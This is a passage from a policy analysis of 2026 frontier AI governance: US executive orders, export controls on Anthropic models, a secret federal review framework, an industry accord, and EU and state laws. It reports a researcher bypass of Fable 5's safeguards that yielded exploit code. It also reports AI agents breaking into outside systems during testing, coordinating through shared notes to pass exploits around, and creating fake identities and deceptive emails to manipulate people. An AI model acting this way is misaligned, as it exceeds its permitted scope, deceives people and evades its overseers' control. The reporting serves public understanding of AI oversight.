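1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and other bodies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body.
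3. **Access.** A developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government can choose together who gets early access. Mondaq notes that this gives officials a role in deciding who receives a model as well as whether it needs special treatment.
5. **No licence.** Officials may not read section 3 as authority for a mandatory system of licences, permits or clearance before release.

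Under the order, the 30 days come before the first release to outside partners, not before public release, where press accounts usually place them. If a company gave its partners a three-week preview, officials could have the model up to 51 days before the public, which would be useful time for patching.

The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model would not become a covered frontier model just because it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or a nerve agent. Such a model may meet the threshold anyway, because leading general-purpose models tend to be good at both biology and hacking, but the order does not instruct the officials reviewing it to test its biological capabilities. This is a serious gap in a policy meant to deal with terrorists. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported on 10 September that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use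 Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. CAISI's separate agreements cover more than hacking, so officials might still find the danger through those agreements.

The clause against licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, omits the clause's limit and contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". Biden had required developers to report to the government but never to ask its permission. Trump's order required nothing of developers, but the Commerce Department could still use export law and did so ten days later.

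### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Only a small group of organisations could use the less restricted Mythos 5, for cyber defence, through Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learnt of their report.

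At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

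Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

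Neither ground fits the case easily. The second concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign national. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export, which is the subject of Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if somebody releases the technology itself. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers, but never see the weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated remote use of software as outside export law when no technology or source code was transferred.

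The department's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because foreign laboratories can train their own models on large numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules on foreigners inside the country exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

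The directive was poorly targeted as a measure against criminals. Any user might have exploited the weakness that Amazon found, but the legal justification concerned foreign military intelligence. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American ransomware gang could have kept access while a Canadian hospital lost it.

The weakness also seems to have been minor. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. On that evidence the marginal risk was close to zero, because an attacker blocked by Anthropic could have done the same work with an older model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it says CAISI tested the safeguards in place before and after the incident and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

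In the government's defence, officials could not have known all this within three days of the launch. When someone gets around a safeguard, it takes time to find out what else the same method unlocks, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had the model. That would justify a short pause, but it is a poor reason for keeping Mythos 5 from its defensive users for two weeks, when Trump had just told officials to help operators of critical infrastructure obtain such tools.

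Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupted honest programmers more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

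These promises resemble the cooperation that the June order described as voluntary. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to impose them again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter.

Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious such a weakness is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting one. They propose scoring a bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is essentially marginal risk, and Amazon's finding would have scored low on it.

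### OpenAI's limited preview

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government the model's capabilities in advance and was limiting the launch at officials' request. OpenAI cited no legal requirement, and the framework promised in the June order did not yet exist.

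The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each by name. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. According to TechSpot, the request followed concerns raised by two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before malicious actors and hostile governments could get the model. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

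Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but OpenAI agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had demonstrated its power over a competitor. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026).

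His answer implied that companies that cooperate have less to fear. Anthropic's experience does not support that, since the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

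Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes anonymously. The framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but neither term has a clear definition. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the framework's scope may be wider than the benchmark in the June order. Officials from several offices carry out the review, and they asked for models as close to launch as possible. During the 30 days, the company keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits employees' access and keeps detailed logs of who uses it.

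Officials excluded open-weight models from the framework and stated that nothing in it restricts such models after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some companies that publish weights are unhappy about the exclusion. These companies avoid the burden of a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Nolan also notes that the exclusion covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

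Leaving out Chinese companies probably makes little difference, since they would be unlikely to volunteer for a review by American intelligence officials. Early review could do more to prevent criminal misuse of an American open-weight model than of a hosted one, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release.

CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for records about the framework, its legal authority and the companies taking part (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

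The government soon handed over 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### When models hacked on their own

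Sections 1 to 3 of Trump's June order deal with people who might use AI against American computers. They don't cover a model that breaks into a computer without being asked to. By the first week of August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed a case in which this happened during testing.

OpenAI's researchers gave a fuller account of the Hugging Face breach at Black Hat, a security conference. They traced it to early May, when agents involved in tests of an unreleased model were struggling to complete security tasks within the normal limits. The agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. According to Nolan, this grew into a kind of message board where they shared partial exploits and handed out work.

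In Meta's case, an outside company called Irregular set up a cybersecurity test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 incorrectly and gave the model internet access by mistake. The model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made changes. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a sealed environment, and that the same kind of set-up error lay behind Anthropic's disclosure. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Careful configuration could prevent such errors, but it would help less against agents that work together to get past limits, as OpenAI's did.

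During cyber tests by Britain's AISI in July, models also took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the models created fake identities and manipulated people who maintain software. They also sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off important safeguards, and it said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. It could not fully explain why the models went beyond the test environment to real targets.

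Weeks earlier, the US government had restricted both of these models because of what hostile people might do with them. The same hacking skill makes a model dangerous whether someone misuses it or it causes an accident in testing, so the NSA's benchmark is relevant to both risks. But a review shortly before release comes too late to prevent accidents in testing. The limits on employee access, which Nolan reads as covering the company's own staff, might help, but they apply only during the review.

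### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with company leaders on 29 September, was the first time the administration dealt directly with models hacking on their own. ("Super intelligence" is now his administration's term for AI in general.) The company signatories were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). The vice-president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

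The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
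3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats and applies during training, but it creates no legal duty. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump described it as morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

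Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government won't appoint an auditor and that there is no single method of testing, although the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. Two auditors could therefore apply different tests to similar models. If an auditor finds that a safeguard doesn't work, it reports to the board committee, which must answer to shareholders and make sure the company fixes the fault. None of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or delay a release.

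The promises may still acquire some legal weight. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. For example, a fraud victim suing a developer for negligence could point to the outside audits that the developer's competitors had promised.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the White House announced dates for putting the Accord into practice. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

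A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about that time. Trump announced it on 4 October and gave it 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

| | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Which harms count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Federal officials, if the developer takes part | Only the developer | Cyber capability in the order; undefined "national security risks" in the framework |
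| Export controls of June 2026 | The government; BIS pointed to CAISI | The Commerce Department, by requiring a licence | Use by foreign military intelligence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | OpenAI and outside testers, with a government preview | The developer, at the government's request | Access by malicious actors and hostile governments |
| White House Accord | The company, then an auditor it hires | Only the company | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking by models |

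### Secrecy, speed and leverage

The administration has kept for itself most decisions about when a model is too dangerous to release, and people who otherwise disagree about regulation object to this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that officials were building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies have read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published. As the title suggests, large companies that know the standards can prepare for them, while smaller competitors have to guess.

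Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration when the June letter arrived. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The letter gave no detailed reasons and concerned a weakness that older models shared.

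Other facts suggest that the controls were not a vendetta. Officials also limited OpenAI's launch, the complaint about Fable 5 came from researchers at another company, and Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. No public evidence shows that politics drove the decision, but the government can't easily prove its good faith while the evaluation stays secret.

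Defenders of executive discretion can point to speed. Kessler explained that a letter like the one to Anthropic does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. If officials learnt that criminals could use a new model to break into banks, a process lasting months would be too slow. Defenders can also point to classified knowledge, since the NSA knows about weaknesses in American systems and foreign hackers' methods that it could not explain in a public rule. The commentary in Semafor's *View* adds that the review is valuable mainly because it gives the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private in any case.

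Some secrecy is justified. Publishing the test questions would tell developers what to train for and might teach attackers something. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the definition of a covered model, the criteria for judging one, or the list of trusted partners. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes roughly this distinction, and argues that hiding the whole process defeats its purpose, because an evaluation that nobody can check gives the public no reason to trust a model.

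Similarly, the need for speed supports an emergency power that expires after a week or two unless officials give reasons to a court or another independent body, but not an open-ended power. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it acts under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Its dispute with the Commerce Department was more about how officials used such a power than whether they should have one.

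### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle some of this by passing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would move oversight of frontier AI into a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that the work belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". The bill also addresses catastrophic risk in general, which could include a biological attack that the cyber benchmark would miss. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to judge hacking skills, so some classified work would still be necessary.

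The Remote Access Security Act would address the legal doubt about the June letter by letting BIS regulate remote access to items already under export control. Mayer Brown reads the bill's existence as a sign that BIS lacks that power today. The bill would strengthen the legal basis for controls on foreign users, but it would not affect an American criminal or, by itself, require the government to publish a standard or give reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

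Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules. If he vetoed one of these bills, its supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

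## The European Union, US states and South Korea: legal duties on developers

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea already have laws of the kind that Congress is still debating. All four work in much the same way. Developers covered by a threshold for models or companies must assess particular risks, adopt safeguards against them and report serious incidents. Authorities can fine developers that don't comply. None of the laws requires a licence before release, so developers make most of the decisions, and any official checks come afterwards.

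The threshold is mainly based on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, used to train a model. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold in operations per second, but that would measure a data centre's speed rather than the compute used to train a model. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but developers can calculate it before training starts. They can't do this for the NSA's classified threshold, which depends on how well the finished model hacks.

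### How weapons and hacking enter EU law

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is building such a model. It can contest the classification by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The Commission can change the compute threshold as technology improves, but had not done so by July 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that the EU adopted that year, did not amend Article 51.

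Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models and the hardware they run on from intruders. The last duty matters for misuse because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

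Weapons and hacking are mentioned in Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, but not in Article 55. A recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty by itself. Recital 110 lists "potential intentional misuse", along with the ways a model could lower barriers to building CBRN weapons or help people find and exploit software flaws. It also lists loss of control, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation.

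The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns some of these examples into requirements for developers who sign it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety and security chapter requires them to assess four risks for every covered model: CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, arguing that the rules stifle innovation, according to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*. A developer that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Commission that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means. It would struggle to do that while ignoring weapons and hacking, because the Commission named both among the risks developers must address in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its announcement that enforcement had begun.

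For a model with a good knowledge of virology, a developer following the Code would take these steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer lists the systemic risks the model might pose, including the four compulsory ones. It repeats the exercise at each major decision, such as a large training run or a release, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy.
2. **Analyse them.** It estimates how likely and how severe each one is. For virology, that could mean testing whether novices get further with the model than without it.
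3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer must already have defined measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what the model can do, and stated which levels it would accept and with what margin for error.
4. **Mitigate or hold back.** If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and goes through the assessment again. It should release the model only when every identified risk is acceptable.

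The third step is the hardest. Suppose a developer had decided in advance not to accept a model that doubled a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. In the eight-week trial described earlier, the estimated factor was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimate is below the developer's limit, but the range extends above it. A cautious company would add safeguards or run a larger trial, but the developer could also release the model and cite the best estimate as justification.

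The Code doesn't settle which of them is right, because it leaves both the line and the margin to the developer. This is close to the weakness that Liam Byrne's committee found in Britain, except that a signatory must submit its written criteria and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An official who thinks a company chose a convenient line can therefore challenge the criteria it submitted. Under the Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

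### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information or access to a model, require further safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

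The access powers go well beyond any that Britain's AISI has in law. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can extend to the source code, the weights and everything that the developer's own staff can reach. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that it does not learn how officials test its model. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has found an infringement on first examination and sees a risk of serious damage.

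So far the European Commission has used its milder tools, and it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. These questions bear directly on misuse, because monitoring is how a developer might notice a trained team like Boko Haram's switching between accounts.

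The most serious cases concern loss of control. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the models that had broken into other organisations' systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Two days later the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

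The Commission may have trouble making its case because the Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use, which gives the Commission a reasonable argument, particularly for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

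In a case about criminal misuse, the model would usually be on the market, so the research exemption would not apply. But the Commission would have to show that the developer had assessed the risk badly or chosen inadequate safeguards. Evidence that a criminal had got past the safeguards would not be enough, because the safeguards on every system AISI has tested can be bypassed with enough effort.

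### California: more than 50 people in a single incident

California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. That total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

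Those duties concern "catastrophic risk". In the text of California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or losses above $1 billion. Some summaries say "50 or more", but exactly 50 victims would not be enough. A single incident has to cause all of the harm, and the model has to have done one of three things:

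- provided expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Only the item on CBRN weapons covers ordinary help to a human attacker. If a gang used a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, directed each stage of the attack itself and caused 60 deaths, the case would fall outside the definition on a plain reading, because people supervised the model throughout. The same attack would qualify if the gang gave the model a target and left it to carry out the attack unsupervised. The bombing and the grid attack that the GAO's investigators planned with chatbots did not involve CBRN weapons, and people would have directed both. Such help is therefore not a catastrophic risk under California's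 definition, however many people it might kill.

Legislators also excluded information that is already public and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes. This resembles a test of marginal risk, except that the information has to be available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous output by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. Otherwise, three releases could each add a little risk and none would seem responsible for the total.

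A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, update it every year and follow it. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, protect whistleblowers and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework.

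SB 53 is essentially a disclosure law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* traces it to the view that governments need to know what models can do and how companies manage the risk. Californian officials can punish a company for hiding a danger or breaking its own rules, but they can't block a release on the grounds that the danger is unacceptable. A company that sets itself lenient rules is also less likely to break them.

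### New York's retreat from "critical harm"

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. In some respects it was narrower than California's law, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

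Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law closely. It uses California's term "catastrophic risk", with the same thresholds of more than 50 people and $1 billion, and does not ban unreasonably risky releases. Legislators also replaced a test based on the cost of computing with the $500 million revenue threshold, as predicted in National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

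The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to file disclosures and publish a risk framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

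### South Korea's shorter list

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's safety duties for frontier models a world first. The claim is defensible for a national law, but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's for three weeks.

The responsible ministry set the compute threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10^26 FLOP in a decree under the Act. Cooley (2026), a law firm, reports that developers of these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and report to the government. The Act does not list weapons or crimes for developers to consider, or set a casualty threshold. Korean officials could therefore ask about fraud as readily as about pathogens, but developers have less guidance on what a good assessment would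 contain.

The penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). A company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the breach. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines.

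| | European Union | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026; fines suspended at first |
| Compute line | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | At least 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue line | None | Above $500 million for the main duties | Above $500 million for the main duties | None |
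| Harm to assess | Systemic risks; the Code always includes CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as California | Risks across the system's life; no list |
| Can officials stop a release? | Yes | No | No | Only by ordering a company to correct a violation |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 30 million won |

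A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

### Two models under four laws

A developer can estimate its training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter is used in about two calculations when the model processes a token and about four more when training corrects the model's errors. Only active parameters count, because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token.

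For a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly five times the EU's threshold and just under half of each of the other three. A model with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would exceed all four thresholds, at 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | 400 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens |
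|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| European Union | Covered, unless the developer shows that the model poses no systemic risk | Covered, with the same right to contest |
| California | Not covered | Covered; main duties only if revenue is above $500 million |
| New York | Not covered | Covered from 1 January 2027; main duties only if revenue is above $500 million |
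| South Korea | Not covered | Above the compute line |

Suppose the smaller model could guide a novice through several steps of making a nerve agent. A developer offering it in the EU would have to test for that ability and decide whether the risk was acceptable. The developer would have no such duty in California, New York or South Korea under these laws. Californians might still benefit from the European rule, since a company that has built a filter for one market has little reason to remove it in another, but they would not benefit if the company decided not to sell in Europe.

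The developer could also bring the smaller model above the higher thresholds later, but that would take another 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, more than the original run used. An improvement on that scale amounts to a new model, so including fine-tuning in the count prevents a company from splitting one large training run into two and calling the second part an adjustment. Counting fine-tuning doesn't catch small changes that make a model much more dangerous.

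In California, the duties attached to the larger model depend on the developer's revenue. Investors might give a new company $3 billion to train the model before the company had any customers. Because investment is not revenue, the company would have to publish a report on the model and disclose incidents, but it would not need the risk framework required of a competitor with an identical model and revenue above the threshold.

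### What the thresholds miss

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training compute. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them for each token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below even the EU's threshold. The Commission could still designate it, but only after someone noticed its capabilities. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability, a developer could match the larger model in the table with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and be covered only by the EU's law.

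The omission of specialised biological models is more deliberate. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate, much lower compute threshold for them, but none of the four laws does. The EU's duties apply only to general-purpose models, which excludes a system that only designs proteins. Such a system would probably be of little use to a novice, who would not know what to ask of it or how to make what it designed, but a trained biologist with bad intentions could get more from it.

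People can also add capability to a model after training, without changing its training compute. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 did so by building software around an existing model. Under the Code, developers of covered models are expected to consider the tools and software that people could foreseeably connect, which addresses part of this problem, but developers of models below the compute threshold do not have to.

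Removing safeguards from an open-weight model is a harder case. The EU normally relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk, so the original developer has the full set of duties. Someone who later removes the model's refusals has almost none, because people who modify a model take on a developer's obligations only exceptionally, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the smaller model in the table. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Most of the 15,000 altered copies on Hugging Face therefore fall outside these duties, although the original developer should have foreseen that people would make them.

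Most crime also falls below the casualty and damage thresholds. The deepfake that cost its victims $25 million would have had to cost them 40 times as much to reach $1 billion. A gang that stole $5 million from each of 300 companies would take $1.5 billion in total, but each theft would be far below the threshold. Hugh Nelson's offences killed nobody, and he could have committed them with an image generator far too small to be covered by any of the four laws.

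In *Risk without borders*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, checked the AI Act against nine kinds of malicious use. It found extensive coverage of only one, surveillance and oppression by the state. It rated fraud, abusive content, disinformation and cyber offence as partly covered, and placed biological and chemical weapons among four kinds with no direct coverage. The finding on fraud is harder to dispute than the one on biological and chemical weapons, which is harsh. The Act itself has only general provisions on these weapons, but the Code, which contains most of the practical detail, requires every signatory to assess CBRN risk.

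### Why legislators accepted the gaps

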